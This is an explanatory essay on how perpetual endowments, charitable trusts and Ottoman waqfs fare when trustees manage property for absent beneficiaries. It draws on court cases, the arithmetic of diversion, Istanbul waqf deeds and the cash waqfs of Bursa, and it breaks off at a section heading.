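# Perpetual endowments, trusts and waqfs: how property fares when agents manage it for absent beneficiaries

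## What a perpetual endowment is and why its beneficiaries cannot supervise it

A perpetual endowment is property that someone sets aside permanently so that its income pays for a stated purpose. Mosques, soup kitchens, monasteries, schools and hospitals have run on endowments for more than a thousand years, and many universities and charities still do. The usual form under Islamic law is the waqf, which is in principle irrevocable and perpetual. English and American founders have mostly used the charitable trust, or a charitable corporation that holds a fund. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) puts the assets of American charities at roughly $2.4 trillion, though only part of that is endowment.

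In an invented example, a landowner leaves a thousand-acre farm, worth $10 million, to feed the poor of her town forever. She is the founder, called a settlor or donor in English and American law. She states the purpose and the rules of management in a document called the deed. The farm is the corpus, as distinct from the income it yields. She names three neighbours as trustees to run it and sets out how to choose their successors. The trustee of a waqf is called a mutawalli. The town's poor are the beneficiaries. Since the founder will not be there to watch the trustees, that job falls to a supervisor, who is a judge, a regulator or, in most American states, the attorney general.

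The poor cannot check on the manager themselves. Those who will be hungry in a hundred years do not exist yet. Those who are hungry now may not be hungry next year, and none of them has a claim to any particular loaf. Some are children, and others could not understand farm accounts. All of them are absent beneficiaries, people who cannot supervise whoever manages property for them. Founders sometimes keep beneficiaries from supervising on purpose. *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (Crawford, 2026) describes a move in American trust law towards "silent trusts", which limit what the beneficiaries know.

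Something much like this happened to a farm in Missouri. Mary Katherine Axtell, who died in 1960, left land in Ray County to become a stock ranch and later a boarding ranch where children aged five to twelve would learn farm life. Surplus money was to pay for the higher education of capable children from two counties. Local parents and children eventually sued the trustee, a trust company, on behalf of a class of at least six thousand people. They alleged that it had never run either kind of ranch or paid for anyone's education.

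In *State Ex Rel. Nixon v. Hutcherson* (2003), the Supreme Court of Missouri held that the class lacked standing, the legal right to bring a particular complaint before a court, so it did not decide whether the allegations were true. Only the attorney general could sue, and the attorney general had joined the trustee in asking for the case to be dismissed. The court reasoned that the people who might benefit from a charity are a large and shifting group, and that if any of them could sue, the trustee might spend the endowment on lawyers. Nor could any of the children prove that they would have received something. People with a "special interest", such as members of a small and identifiable group, can still sue, so a founder who sets out to help more people leaves each of them with a weaker right to complain.

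### Why a company's owners are better placed

A perpetual endowment has what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose conduct the principal cannot fully observe. Agency costs are the resulting losses plus the expense of trying to prevent them. In a company, the main problem of this kind is between shareholders and managers. *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law* (Sitkoff 2004) points out that a private trust, such as a family trust, has two such problems. The trustee may neglect what the founder wanted, and may also neglect what the beneficiaries need. These wishes and needs can conflict.

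Shareholders can protect themselves by demanding information, voting on the board, suing or selling their shares. Klick and Sitkoff regard suing and voting as fairly weak, because a small shareholder who does either bears most of the cost while other shareholders get most of the gain. Selling is more powerful. If managers run a company badly, its share price falls, and a buyer can acquire control cheaply, replace the managers and profit as the price recovers. Managers who know this have a reason to run the company well, even if most shareholders don't monitor them.

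The beneficiary of a family trust usually cannot sell her interest or easily remove the trustee, but she can sue, and the threat of a suit is her main protection. This is also why the law traditionally requires a private trust to have an identifiable beneficiary. A charitable trust has no such beneficiary. Our farm has no shares, so there is no share price whose fall could alert outsiders to a problem, and no bidder who could profit by replacing the trustees. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, adds that nonprofit boards generally choose their own successors, and that most nonprofits have no benchmark like a share price for tying a manager's pay to performance.

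Supervision therefore falls to a public official, who is another agent with his own interests. American attorneys general are mostly elected, and most of them assign few lawyers, if any, to charities. They win no votes by pursuing mismanagement that the public hasn't heard about, and in a well-publicized case they may win votes by taking the wrong side. Klick and Sitkoff studied what they consider an example of the latter.

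The Milton Hershey School Trust in Pennsylvania supported a boarding school for about 1,700 needy children. By the mid-2000s the trust was worth $8.8 billion, more than half of it in shares of one company, the chocolate maker Hershey. In July 2002 its trustees announced a plan to sell their controlling stake and spread the risk. The company's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale, arguing that it would hurt the local community. The trustees backed down, the shares fell to $65, and the attorney general ran television advertisements saying he had saved over 6,000 jobs. After adjusting for movements in the wider market, Klick and Sitkoff estimate that the intervention left roughly $850 million of agency costs in place within the trust.

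This is one trust in unusual circumstances, as they acknowledge, so the figure is weak evidence of the size of the problem elsewhere. Part of the jump may reflect the premium that buyers pay for control of any company, rather than slack oversight by the trustees. They answer that the trustees could have collected that premium for the school and did not. A harder objection is that another $850 million might never have reached a child, since the trust's income, as the trial judge noted, had always exceeded the school's expenses. But the children had no say either way, and in 2006 Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that even the school's alumni association could not sue the trustees.

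Reformers have tried to find someone else to act for the beneficiaries. A founder may now sue to enforce a charitable trust under *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 405*, but this helps only while the founder is alive. *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations* proposes that charities or their founders hire independent monitors with the power to go to court. Competition among the monitors is meant to keep them honest. Someone would still have to choose the farm's monitor and notice if he stopped doing the job.

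Glaeser nevertheless thinks nonprofits work surprisingly well, and writes that "widespread looting of endowments is almost unheard of." He credits competition for customers and donors. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2026) argues that a shared purpose can replace shareholder control by restraining managers and motivating staff. Both arguments fit a hospital better than the farm, because a hospital has to attract patients, doctors and gifts. A fully endowed farm needs no donors, and the people who eat its bread do not pay for it. In Glaeser's own model, insiders gain influence as a nonprofit grows richer.

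### Capture, rigidity, drift and confiscation

Endowed property can fail its purpose in four main ways. One is capture, in which trustees, supervisors or their allies get benefits meant for others. The trustees of the farm might rent the best fields to a cousin at half the market rate, or pay themselves large fees for attending meetings.

Rigidity is waste that arises when circumstances change and nobody can change the terms of the deed. Brody (2004), in *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts*, recounts the best-known American case. In 1975 Beryl Buck left oil shares worth $10 million for the benefit of Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the country. Ten years later the shares were worth $400 million. A trustee asked the court to let it spend some of the income in the wider San Francisco Bay area, and the attorney general objected. The court refused the request, reasoning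 that Marin could use all the money effectively and that the restriction was clear.

Drift is the gradual movement of an endowment's use away from the founder's purpose. Glaeser's example is American hospitals, many of which began as charities for the poor controlled by their donors. As they grew richer, they came to reflect the research interests of their leading doctors. This is close to capture, since the doctors plainly gained, but patients may have gained too.

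Confiscation occurs when a state takes endowed property. Soon after Greece broke away from the Ottoman Empire, its government expropriated waqf land amounting to about a third of the country's area, according to *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (Kuran, 2001). The poor can lose the property that supports them in this way even when the trustees are honest and the deed is sensible.

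### Tight rules against discretion

A founder who fears capture will want to write strict rules. Kuran imagines a waqf farm whose founder stipulated that it should grow cabbages. The mutawalli, or trustee, could not turn it into an apple orchard, even if apples would earn the beneficiaries much more. The local judge was also bound to enforce the founder's wishes, and to block any trustee who tried to disguise a change as repairs.

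If a deed requires the trustee to grow cabbages, anyone can see whether he is obeying it. Whether an orchard would be a better use of the land is a matter of judgement, and a trustee who is allowed to judge can plant the orchard, lease it cheaply to a friend and call it an improvement. A rule that prevents this also prevents a sensible trustee from planting an orchard for good reasons. A company's owners can largely avoid this trade-off by letting the managers choose the crop and judging them by the results. When nobody can assess the results on the beneficiaries' behalf, almost the only test left is whether the trustee has obeyed the deed.

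Kuran argues that founders had good reason to choose strict terms. Their economies changed very slowly, so they could reasonably think that fixing how a farm was used would cost little compared with what a trustee with more discretion might embezzle. The costs grew later, when trade and technology began to change within a single lifetime. A second reason for strictness, which Brody also finds in American law, is that people give more readily if they expect their wishes to hold after their death. Courts therefore enforce those wishes, often forever.

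Both legal traditions allow some departures from a founder's terms. Istibdal is the exchange of a waqf's property for other property, or its sale to buy a replacement. Under cy-près, a court redirects a charity whose purpose has failed to a purpose as near as possible to the original. Both add flexibility by giving discretion to a trustee or a judge, but the founder wrote strict rules because she did not trust people in those positions with much discretion. Kuran shows that mutawallis and judges often found ways around even strict rules, and he thinks this habit taught generations of officials that breaking rules was normal.

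### The arithmetic of perpetuity

Forever is a long time for a small loss to compound. Ignoring inflation, the yearly growth of a corpus is simple to write down:

growth = real return − payout − costs − diversion

Each term is a percentage of the corpus, and after *t* years the corpus equals its starting value times (1 + growth)^*t*. If the farm returns 5% a year, the trustees spend 4% on bread, and running costs take 1%, growth is zero. The poor get $400,000 worth of bread every year and the farm stays at a thousand acres.

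If a trustee diverts another 1% of the endowment's value each year and covers it by selling land, he sells ten acres for $100,000 in the first year and 1% of the remaining land each year after that. After a century, about 37% of the land (0.99 to the power 100) is left. Those 366 acres provide $146,000 worth of bread a year.

| Diverted each year | Left after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
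|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 1 point | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 2 points | 36% | 13% | 2% |

The harm to the poor depends on where the trustee takes the money from. If he takes his $100,000 from the bread budget, they lose a quarter of their food at once and will probably complain. If he sells land instead, they lose nothing in the first year and less than a tenth after ten years. It takes 29 years for their bread to fall below what they would have had if he had taken the money from the budget. But over the whole century, they lose about 37% of their bread if he sells land, compared with 25% if he takes from the budget. Most of the loss from selling land falls on people who were not born when the sales began.

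Even if nobody steals from an endowment, its returns may barely cover its spending. In *The Rate of Return on Real Estate*, Chambers, Spaenjers and Steiner (2021) used the property records of Oxford and Cambridge colleges to estimate returns in the twentieth century. After costs, farmland returned about 4.5% a year in real terms and housing 2.3%. A college that spent 4% a year could just about have maintained the real value of an endowment held in farmland. An endowment held in housing would have shrunk by 1.7% a year, leaving 18% of its original value after a century. An earlier version of the study found that running costs took about a third of the gross yield, compared with a fifth in the example of the invented farm.

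Bad luck and theft are therefore hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose yearly returns have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The average over *n* years then has a standard error of 10 divided by the square root of *n*, so a one-point shortfall in the average reaches two standard errors only after 400 years. A beneficiary who could see only the farm's total value would need about that long to be reasonably sure that something was wrong, while a competent auditor with the accounts might find it in the first year.

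The subject has become topical because some writers on AI expect people to live as owners of capital they neither run nor understand. In principle, such owners would be better placed than the town's poor because they could still vote, sue and sell, but they would have to know when to do so.

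## Ottoman waqfs: property bound forever to the founder's deed

In 1552 Hürrem, the wife of the Ottoman sultan Süleyman the Magnificent, endowed a soup kitchen in Jerusalem, along with a mosque and two hostels for pilgrims and travellers. To fund this large waqf, known as the Haseki Sultan complex, she gave 26 villages, several shops, a covered bazaar, eleven flour mills, two soap works and two bathhouses. Their revenue kept the kitchen going for centuries. By the end of the eighteenth century the Ottoman Empire had about 20,000 waqfs, whose combined income equalled a third of the state's revenue, according to an estimate that Kuran cites. Waqfs paid for most of the region's medieval mosques, and founders also endowed hospitals, guild picnics, rare roses and the care of storks.

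### How a founder set up a waqf

The Qur'an does not mention the waqf. Its legal form took shape from about 755, more than a century after Muhammad's death, and jurists justified it mainly by reports of what he and his companions said and did. In one report Umar, the second caliph, asks how to use a plot of land in a way that pleases God. Muhammad tells him to put it beyond "sale, gift, or inheritance" and give its revenue to the poor. Hoexter, in *The Idea of Charity*, traces the waqf's permanence to the founder's hopes for the afterlife. A good deed earned a reward for as long as it went on, so a founder who wanted an eternal reward had to endow a charity that would last forever.

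A founder had to own the property, which under the classical rules had to be land or buildings. The founder declared, usually in writing, that it would serve a stated purpose forever, and registered the waqf with an Islamic court. Founders also named the first mutawalli, and many named themselves. They usually set a rule for choosing later ones, but if the deed provided no successor, the local judge appointed one.

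The mutawalli hired the staff, collected the income and spent it as the deed required. In a family waqf, whose main beneficiaries were the founder's relatives, he normally kept 10% to 15% of the income, or more where local custom allowed. On the invented farm, which earns $500,000 a year, that would be $50,000 to $75,000. Some founders instead let the mutawalli keep whatever was left after all other expenses. Kuran points out that this encouraged him to interpret the waqf's social obligations narrowly.

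The judge supervised waqfs, settling disputes, enforcing the deed and ruling on any sale of property. In sixteenth-century Trabzon, on the Black Sea, the mutawallis of one bathhouse needed official permission even to make repairs. Judges generally kept a close watch only on charitable waqfs, not family ones.

Outsiders could reach this judge more easily than the children of Ray County could reach a Missouri court. Relatives whom a founder had cut out often sued, and people with little or no stake in a waqf could also file complaints. Some hoped to win concessions from the relatives the founder had favoured. The lawsuits did check mutawallis, but they did not necessarily help the poor.

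### A bargain with rulers

Waqf property usually paid little or no tax and was supposed to stay in the waqf system forever, so each new waqf could shrink the revenue of every later ruler. Kuran's explanation of why rulers put up with this begins with the insecurity of private wealth. Muslim rulers changed taxes when it suited them, and in a fiscal emergency they often seized the estates of their own officials. A sultan could promise to stop, but nobody could hold him to the promise when he needed money for the next war.

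The waqf made the promise more believable because its property was sacred, and a sultan who took it risked looking impious. Economists call such an arrangement a credible commitment device, because it penalizes someone for breaking a promise they would otherwise be free to break. In return, founders supplied fountains, schools and inns that made the ruler popular at no cost to his treasury. Officials might have objected to the lost taxes, but they were rich themselves and wanted somewhere safe to put their own estates.

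Kuran infers this bargain, which nobody negotiated, largely from who gained. The early rules suited landowners, a growing class in Syria and Iraq, but gave no such protection to the owners of coin and merchandise. They also excluded most Christians and Jews, who had little political power. Rulers could enforce their side of the bargain, because a rich man who founded no waqf gave the sovereign a widely accepted excuse to confiscate his property.

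Sacred status protected waqfs well, but not completely, from confiscation. In the two and a half centuries before the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, at least six of its rulers tried to confiscate major waqfs and mostly failed, chiefly because judges resisted. In the 1470s the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II turned hundreds of waqf villages into state property, partly to pay for his army. The backlash influenced the struggle over who would succeed him, and his son gave the lands back.

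A family waqf gave its founder most of a waqf's protection while he gave up little of the income. An official could endow his estate, appoint himself mutawalli, hire his relatives and devote a modest share of the income to a school or a fountain. He could also avoid Islamic inheritance law, which reserves two-thirds of an estate for relatives in fixed shares and gives a daughter half as much as a son. A waqf let him keep the estate in one piece, favour one child or leave out his daughters. Some officials used waqfs to launder property they had taken from the state.

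If fear of confiscation drove people to found family waqfs, these should have been rarer where property was safe. Research by the historian Haim Gerber, which Kuran reports, fits this prediction. In seventeenth-century Bursa, where the state rarely seized estates, few new waqfs were family waqfs. High officials lived in greater danger in seventeenth-century Istanbul and nineteenth-century Egypt, and they seem to have founded more family waqfs. The comparison covers only a few places, and their inheritance customs also differed.

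### Who benefited in Istanbul

Adıgüzel and Kuran (2024), in *Keeping while Giving*, tried to measure how much charity rulers got from this bargain. They used 2,394 deeds from Istanbul, dated from the Ottoman conquest of the city in 1453 to the founding of the Turkish Republic in 1923. For the period up to 1600, they took 1,195 deeds from randomly chosen neighbourhoods in a census of the city's waqfs. For later years, they took 1,172 deeds from court registers chosen at random from a catalogue, and added 27 deeds that the catalogue had missed.

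They studied only what they call regular waqfs, whose deeds an Islamic judge ratified in court. State waqfs, such as Hürrem's, were founded by sultans, their relatives and their top officials, and went through a separate procedure. Istanbul had 447 state waqfs and about 17,500 regular ones. The table shows the immediate purposes of the regular waqfs. The shares add up to more than 100% because a founder could choose several purposes.

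| Immediate purpose | Share of regular waqfs |
|---|---|
| Income or housing for the founder or the founder's family | 67.3% |
| Prayers and other religious services | 38.5% |
| Non-religious services, mostly water supply | 10.9% |
| Education | 7.9% |
| Support for the poor | 6.1% |

Elsewhere the same paper gives the top figure as 64.5%, but on either count founders provided for themselves and their families more than ten times as often as for the poor. A typical founder was İskender, a commoner who in 1570 endowed a house in an orchard. He would live there first, then his wife, then his children and their descendants. When the family died out, the house would go to the imam of the neighbourhood mosque, who was to recite part of the Qur'an every day in front of local residents, wherever he could most easily reach them.

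Women founded more than a third of the waqfs. Women outside the highest elite and converts to Islam were more likely than male commoners to provide for themselves through their waqfs. Adıgüzel and Kuran think these groups had the most to fear for their property. Even charitable gifts could be partly selfish. Founders who endowed a public fountain often placed it near their own house, with pipes leading inside.

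Most waqf deeds do not state what the property was worth, but those of cash waqfs, which lent out money at interest, do. Their founders assigned almost three-quarters of the spending they specified to prayers, often for their own souls, and less than 2% to the poor. Even if all these waqfs had survived and every loan had been repaid, their entire income could have fed at most one in 125 of Istanbul's Muslims.

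Older scholarship is more favorable to waqfs. The historian Bahaeddin Yediyıldız studied 324 waqfs founded in the eighteenth century within the borders of modern Turkey. According to Kuran, he found that 18% were purely charitable, 75% were family waqfs that also devoted significant resources to outsiders, and only 7% gave outsiders nothing. Yediyıldız wrote that an Ottoman subject could be born in a waqf house, study from waqf books, draw a waqf salary and end up in a waqf coffin. *Foundation and City*, a history of Istanbul's waqfs, even suggests that little would remain of Ottoman cities without them.

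Part of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. Yediyıldız mixed state waqfs with regular ones, and half of his sample paid for some non-religious service. A family waqf that kept most of its income and maintained a fountain with the rest can count as charity or as a wealth shelter. Later papers also report his figures inconsistently. In a 2001 article, Kuran writes that the ruling class founded 80% to 90% of eighteenth-century Turkish waqfs, while Adıgüzel and Kuran put the share at 38.4%. Both papers cite the same table in Yediyıldız's book, so either at least one misreads it or they define the ruling class very differently.

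A few waqfs were enormous, so money matters more here than the number of deeds. *The Vakif Institution in 16th-Century Istanbul* sorted 2,447 waqfs by size ("vakif" is the Turkish form of the word). Even without the sultans' own waqfs, the largest 5% had 78.8% of the income and the smallest 75% had 4.7%. Adıgüzel and Kuran accept that regular waqfs held only a small fraction of Istanbul's waqf wealth. Their study is therefore good evidence about the typical founder but much weaker evidence about where most of the money went.

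That depends on the state waqfs, and nobody has systematically measured their effect on inequality. The limited evidence gives some reason for doubt. At many of the great public kitchens, scholars, travellers, dignitaries and the waqf's employees had priority, and the poor ate only if any food remained.

Defenders of the waqf can also reply that the final beneficiary of every waqf had to be the poor or some equally permanent charity, because a waqf's purpose had to be able to last forever and families die out. Hoexter finds that much property in Ottoman towns did reach charitable beneficiaries in this way. Adıgüzel and Kuran are more sceptical. Founders often named the poor of Medina, in Arabia, as the final beneficiaries, yet Medina stayed poor until the oil boom. Local elites took much of what was meant for its poor, and many waqfs ran out of money long before the poor were due to benefit.

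### How the deed tied the mutawalli's hands

Kuran calls the governing principle of the waqf "static perpetuity". The purpose was irrevocable, and ordinarily even the founder could not alter it. The way the mutawalli pursued that purpose was almost as hard to change. If the founder had not mentioned some kind of spending, the law presumed she would have refused it. If the deed did not mention repairs, for example, the mutawalli could not, in principle, cut wages to mend the roof.

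At the Haseki Sultan complex in 1789, some employees asked for a money changer to help with the growing volume of cash. The mutawalli refused because Hürrem's deed, by then 237 years old, did not provide for one.

Kuran uses an invented case to show how a waqf's purpose could become useless. A founder endows a caravanserai, an inn for merchants travelling by caravan. Two centuries later the trade route has moved and the inn is empty. Unless the founder allowed for this, the mutawalli cannot spend the income on a port that merchants now use, or even on another caravanserai along the new route.

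Eventually, the income would go to a soup kitchen or a shelter, because the poor were the residual beneficiary of every waqf. This kept resources from lying idle forever, but it didn't help the merchants. An English court applying cy-près would have tried to serve them. The waqf rule presumably also worked slowly, because an inn that still had three guests a week had not clearly failed.

Kuran also raises the possibility, without endorsing it, that the rule sent too much money into poor relief. Istanbul's waqf kitchens fed up to 30,000 people a day in a city of about 700,000, and some historians have blamed them for creating an idle class. Kuran's later work with Adıgüzel makes this less likely, since it found that few regular waqfs supported the poor and that the large kitchens often served the well-connected.

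Ottoman founders knew that circumstances would change, so their deeds typically included a standard list of operational changes that the mutawalli could make. Unless the founder had specified otherwise, the deed allowed only one set of changes. If a mutawalli reorganised a waqf in 1650, his successors in 1750 and 1850 were bound by his decisions.

Two other restrictions became more harmful as towns grew. A waqf could not pool its resources with others unless its founder had allowed it, so several small waqfs might each maintain a short stretch of road or water pipe that one large waqf could have maintained more cheaply. A mutawalli also could not broaden a waqf's purpose, so a waqf founded to help the victims of one flood could help the victims of the next but could not build a dam to prevent flooding.

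### Ways round the deed, and what they cost

Some founders gave their mutawallis permission to sell or exchange property. Without it, a mutawalli who wanted to exchange a ruined shop for a sound one (istibdal) needed exceptional circumstances and a judge willing to approve the exchange. Only some schools of Islamic law allowed such exchanges, and on a strict view the property had to be producing no revenue.

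An honest exchange preserved the endowment's value, but a mutawalli could also use an exchange to enrich himself. He could swap the waqf's good farm for his uncle's bad one and share the gain with the judge who certified that the swap was necessary. Outsiders would have trouble spotting the loss because the waqf would still own a farm. Just before the Ottomans took Egypt, a judge in Cairo ruled that someone who wanted to build a mansion could buy the land under al-Azhar, one of the most famous mosques in Islam.

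Leases offered another way around the restrictions. Classical law limited leases of waqf buildings to one year and of land to three, to stop mutawallis from giving property away under the name of a lease. But tenants had little reason to make major repairs if they might soon have to leave. Mutawallis and tenants therefore signed long contracts that lapsed for a few days at intervals and then resumed. Tenants began to invest in the property, and then to pass it on to their children. Eventually, many waqfs could neither raise the rent nor take the property back, and some tenants' descendants claimed to own it outright.

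Even when the waqf remained the legal owner, a fixed rent could leave it with very little. If prices rise by 2% a year, the same rent buys only 37% as much after fifty years and 14% as much after a century.

Under a "double-rent" lease, the tenant paid a large sum up front and a small rent each year after. The large payment could restore a burnt-out building when the waqf had no money. It also arrived while the current mutawalli was in charge, leaving his successors with only the small rents. Adıgüzel and Kuran call this lease the main way waqf property became private. Judges who were supposed to protect the waqfs knowingly allowed this, and the waqfs lost their most productive assets.

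The third escape from the founder's deed was interpretation. Gerber describes a richly endowed mosque in the seventeenth century whose congregation had moved away. A Palestinian jurist was asked whether its endowment could go to another mosque, and he answered that there was "room for disagreement". In practice this answer allowed a reasonable transfer, whatever the founder had said, and the transfer seems to have harmed no one.

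Creative interpretation of the founder's deed had worse results at the Haseki Sultan complex in Jerusalem. Hürrem had dedicated it to the poor and the weak, and to righteous believers who lived near the city's holy places. Almost any Muslim in the area could claim to belong to one of these groups. By the eighteenth century, some of Jerusalem's richest families were drawing income from the waqf, and an Ottoman governor had joined its payroll and was using the waqf for patronage. The government in Istanbul tried several times to cut the list of beneficiaries, but each time the managers resumed adding members of the upper classes.

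Hürrem's waqf therefore suffered from both rigidity and capture. Her deed prevented the appointment of a money changer, but its strict terms protected the beneficiaries only where she had been specific. She had been vague about who the beneficiaries were, which let a governor live off the soup kitchen.

### Did rigidity hold back the economy?

Kuran argues that waqfs tied up a great deal of land and capital in old uses, and that their managers, the mutawallis, could not openly merge or reorganise them into something like a European town corporation. When cities came to need sewers and water piped to each house, waqfs could not supply them. Istanbul and Tunis set up European-style municipalities in the 1850s, and states found it easier to take over waqfs that had lost public respect. He thinks the long-term result was a weaker economy and civil society.

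Hoexter's work on Algiers is the best evidence that managers could run waqfs flexibly. The city's largest public foundation collected endowments for the poor of Mecca and Medina. According to her book *Endowments, rulers, and community*, it had barely existed two centuries before the French arrived in 1830, but by then it controlled close to 1,750 properties. Its managers bought, sold and exchanged property shrewdly. Her article *Adaptation to changing circumstances* (1997) shows that exchanges and perpetual leases were originally a remedy for dilapidated property, but in the last decades of Ottoman rule the managers extended them to buildings in good condition if the waqf gained by it. Clancy-Smith, reviewing the book, describes a "constant dialogue" between the letter of the law and the needs of the community.

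Ronald Jennings found similar flexibility in sixteenth-century Trabzon, where some founders told their mutawallis to use their own judgement in business and the courts tolerated many adaptations. Mutawallis there leased unproductive property at low rents, for terms long enough to persuade tenants to improve it. Hoexter concludes that such devices kept waqfs from becoming a serious obstacle to economic development.

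This report takes the findings of Jennings and Gerber from Kuran's own article. He replies that this evidence shows change was possible but not that it was easy. A mutawalli who relied on an ambiguity in the deed could end up in court, where one judge might follow the founder's words and another her intentions. Many mutawallis presumably never tried, and court records would not show the changes they didn't attempt.

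The last point is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test. If recorded changes prove little and missing ones cannot be seen, historians need another measure, such as the yields of similar waqf and private farms. Kuran offers reasoning and examples instead. He also links the habit of evading waqf rules to modern corruption. In 2000, five largely Muslim countries of the Middle East and North Africa averaged 4.3 on a ten-point index of clean business dealings, against 7.7 in Western Europe. That comparison is weak evidence because too much else happened in the intervening centuries.

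His comparison with Europe is stronger. European founders also tried to tie up property forever, but English judges were discouraging such arrangements by the fourteenth century, and a French law of 1560 stopped founders from binding more than two generations. Hoexter herself cites a study by the historian Gabriel Baer, which found that endowments in other civilisations were in many ways more flexible than the waqf. Middle Eastern waqfs could adapt, but probably with more trouble than European endowments. No one has proved that the difference was large enough to affect the growth of whole economies.

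Algiers may also be a poor guide to ordinary waqfs. Hoexter attributes the foundation's policy partly to conditions particular to the city. The government appointed all four members of the foundation's governing body, two from the Turkish military class and two from the local population, and managers with that backing could get an exchange approved more easily than the caretaker of a single shop could. Small waqfs were probably the most rigid. But if waqf wealth elsewhere was as concentrated in large foundations as it was in sixteenth-century Istanbul, the rigidity of small waqfs harmed the economy less than one would expect from how many there were.

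The same official backing also harmed the beneficiaries. The government of Algiers decided how much of the foundation's income to send to Arabia and spent some of the rest on other public needs, although the poor of Mecca and Medina were the only legitimate recipients under waqf law. The endowment grew for most of two centuries, but they received only part of its income. They lived thousands of kilometres away and had no say in how it was spent.

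## The cash waqfs of Bursa: trustees who borrowed from their own funds

In 1676 Mehmed Ali endowed 50 gruş (large silver coins) to fund a yearly feast for poor Muslims at a dervish lodge in Bursa, a silk town in north-western Anatolia. He gave the money to a trustee, or mutawalli, who was to lend it at 10% to 11% a year against good security and spend the interest, about 5 gruş a year, on the feast. *Ottoman Cash Waqfs Revisited* (Cizakca 2010) takes the case from the town's court records.

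This was a cash waqf, an endowment of money instead of land or buildings. Such waqfs were rare for centuries, but by the sixteenth century they made up more than half of all new Ottoman waqfs, according to Kuran. Loans usually ran for a year, so a mutawalli could move the money from a failing trade to a growing one by choosing a different borrower, an option that the mutawalli of an empty caravanserai didn't have.

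### Was it lawful?

Critics objected that a waqf must last forever, and a fund of coins might not because money is easy to lose. Lending the money at interest also looked like riba, the gain on loans that Islamic law forbids.

Defenders of cash waqfs could draw on the Hanafi school of law, which the Ottomans followed. It allowed people to endow movable goods where this was the local custom, and Zufar, an eighth-century Hanafi jurist, had approved of endowing cash. He wanted the trustee to put the money into a partnership with a merchant and share the profits. Such partnerships could lose money, which is probably why trustees seldom used them.

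Most of the cash waqfs lent by istiglal, in which the borrower sold his house to the waqf on paper and rented it back. A man who needed 100 gruş received that sum as the price of his house, kept living there and paid rent, often exactly 10 gruş a year. When he returned the 100 gruş, the house was his again. IslamicMarkets' *Cash Waqfs in the Ottoman Economy*, an extract from Cizakca's 2000 book, calls this rent "economic interest" because it worked like interest, although the courts did not class it as riba.

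Some modern jurists argue that the payment was really a share of the borrower's profit. Cizakca tested this on 1,563 Bursa waqfs from 1667 to 1805. Profit shares would have risen and fallen with profits, but all except four of the waqfs earned a steady 9% to 12%.

Çivizade, a critic of cash waqfs who held the empire's highest religious office, persuaded Süleyman the Magnificent to ban them. The sultan lifted the ban in 1548, after hearing that it was doing social harm and that other leading jurists thought cash waqfs valid. Historians used to believe that nobody raised riba directly until the jurist Birgivi did so in 1571. Kabaoğlu (2025), in *Süreç Olarak Riba*, corrects them using two surviving accounts of the 1548 decree, which refers to keeping Muslims free from "the scent of riba". The decree also ordered judges to carry out the transactions themselves and not leave them to deputies,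 preachers or imams.

Kuran stresses that the defenders argued mostly that cash waqfs were popular, and he regards popularity as an irreligious test. That seems a little unfair, since Hanafi law already accepted custom as a reason to allow an endowment of movable property.

Jurists went on arguing for more than a century over whether cash waqfs were valid and irrevocable, so founders routinely staged a lawsuit to get a court ruling on their side. Mehmed Ali demanded his 50 gruş back from his mutawalli, on the ground that some great jurists thought such a waqf invalid or revocable. The mutawalli refused, citing other jurists, and the judge ruled that the waqf was irrevocable.

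### What the registers show

About seventy volumes of cash waqf censuses survive among Bursa's court records. Cizakca compiled 2,688 waqf accounts from registers roughly twenty years apart, from 1555 to 1823. He matched the accounts district by district and identified 761 separate waqfs. Of these, 148 (19%) lasted more than a century.

"About a fifth" is a rough figure for the share of waqfs that lasted a century. The true share could be higher, because clerks often left out the district, which made a waqf impossible to trace, and because a waqf founded after 1723 could not have completed a century by the last register. It could also be lower, because Cizakca seems to have counted only waqfs that appear in more than one register. If so, the 761 exclude any that collapsed within a few years.

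From 1749 the clerks also listed the borrowers. In a quarter of the accounts for 1767, Cizakca found 1,662 borrowers who owed 117,084 gruş. Multiplying by four gives more than 6,600 borrowers and almost half a million gruş, in a town of about 60,000 people. *Determinants of cash waqf finance capital in the Ottoman Empire* (Altay and Bulut, 2025) gives his count for 1749 to 1785 as 2,656 loans from 245 waqfs, or about eleven per waqf.

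The loans were small, averaging 53 gruş in 1749 and 76 in 1785, and Cizakca concludes that most went to consumers. The silk trade never took more than 3% of the credit. Each waqf required a house as security, so a silk merchant would have needed five houses to borrow from five waqfs.

One waqf's accounts for 1785 show how a fund could grow. It helped the residents of Bursa's Orhan Gazi district to pay their taxes.

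| Orhan Gazi district waqf, 1785 | Gruş |
|---|---|
| Original corpus | 2,377.5 |
| Profit kept from the previous year | 166.5 |
| Gifts from other waqfs | 185 |
| **Total lent, to 20 borrowers** | **2,729** |
| Interest earned (9.4%) | 257.5 |
| Spent on taxes, prayers, candles, the mutawalli and the bookkeeper | 86.5 |
| Kept and added to the corpus | 171 |

The waqf spent only a third of its income, so its corpus grew by 6% that year, not counting new gifts. The gifts came from two smaller waqfs. Most of the money was for recitals of a poem about the Prophet's birth, and the rest was for candles.

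A cash waqf had to add to its capital to preserve its value in silver. *A Temporal and Gender-Based Analysis on the Ottoman Cash Waqfs* (Altay and Bulut, 2024) cites research finding that the akçe, the small Ottoman coin, fell from 0.6 grams of silver to 0.1 between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. A waqf that spent all its interest throughout that period would have ended with the same number of coins but only a sixth of the silver. Over two hundred years, this is a loss of about 0.9% a year. A waqf earning 11% could have offset the loss by adding roughly a twelfth of its interest to its capital.

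Cizakca examined 36 of the 148 long-lived waqfs and found that 29, or 81%, had added to their original capital. He concludes that growth helped them survive. It probably did, but he did not compare them with waqfs that failed, and a fund that lasts a hundred years has more time to receive gifts.

### How a fixed rate paid the trustee

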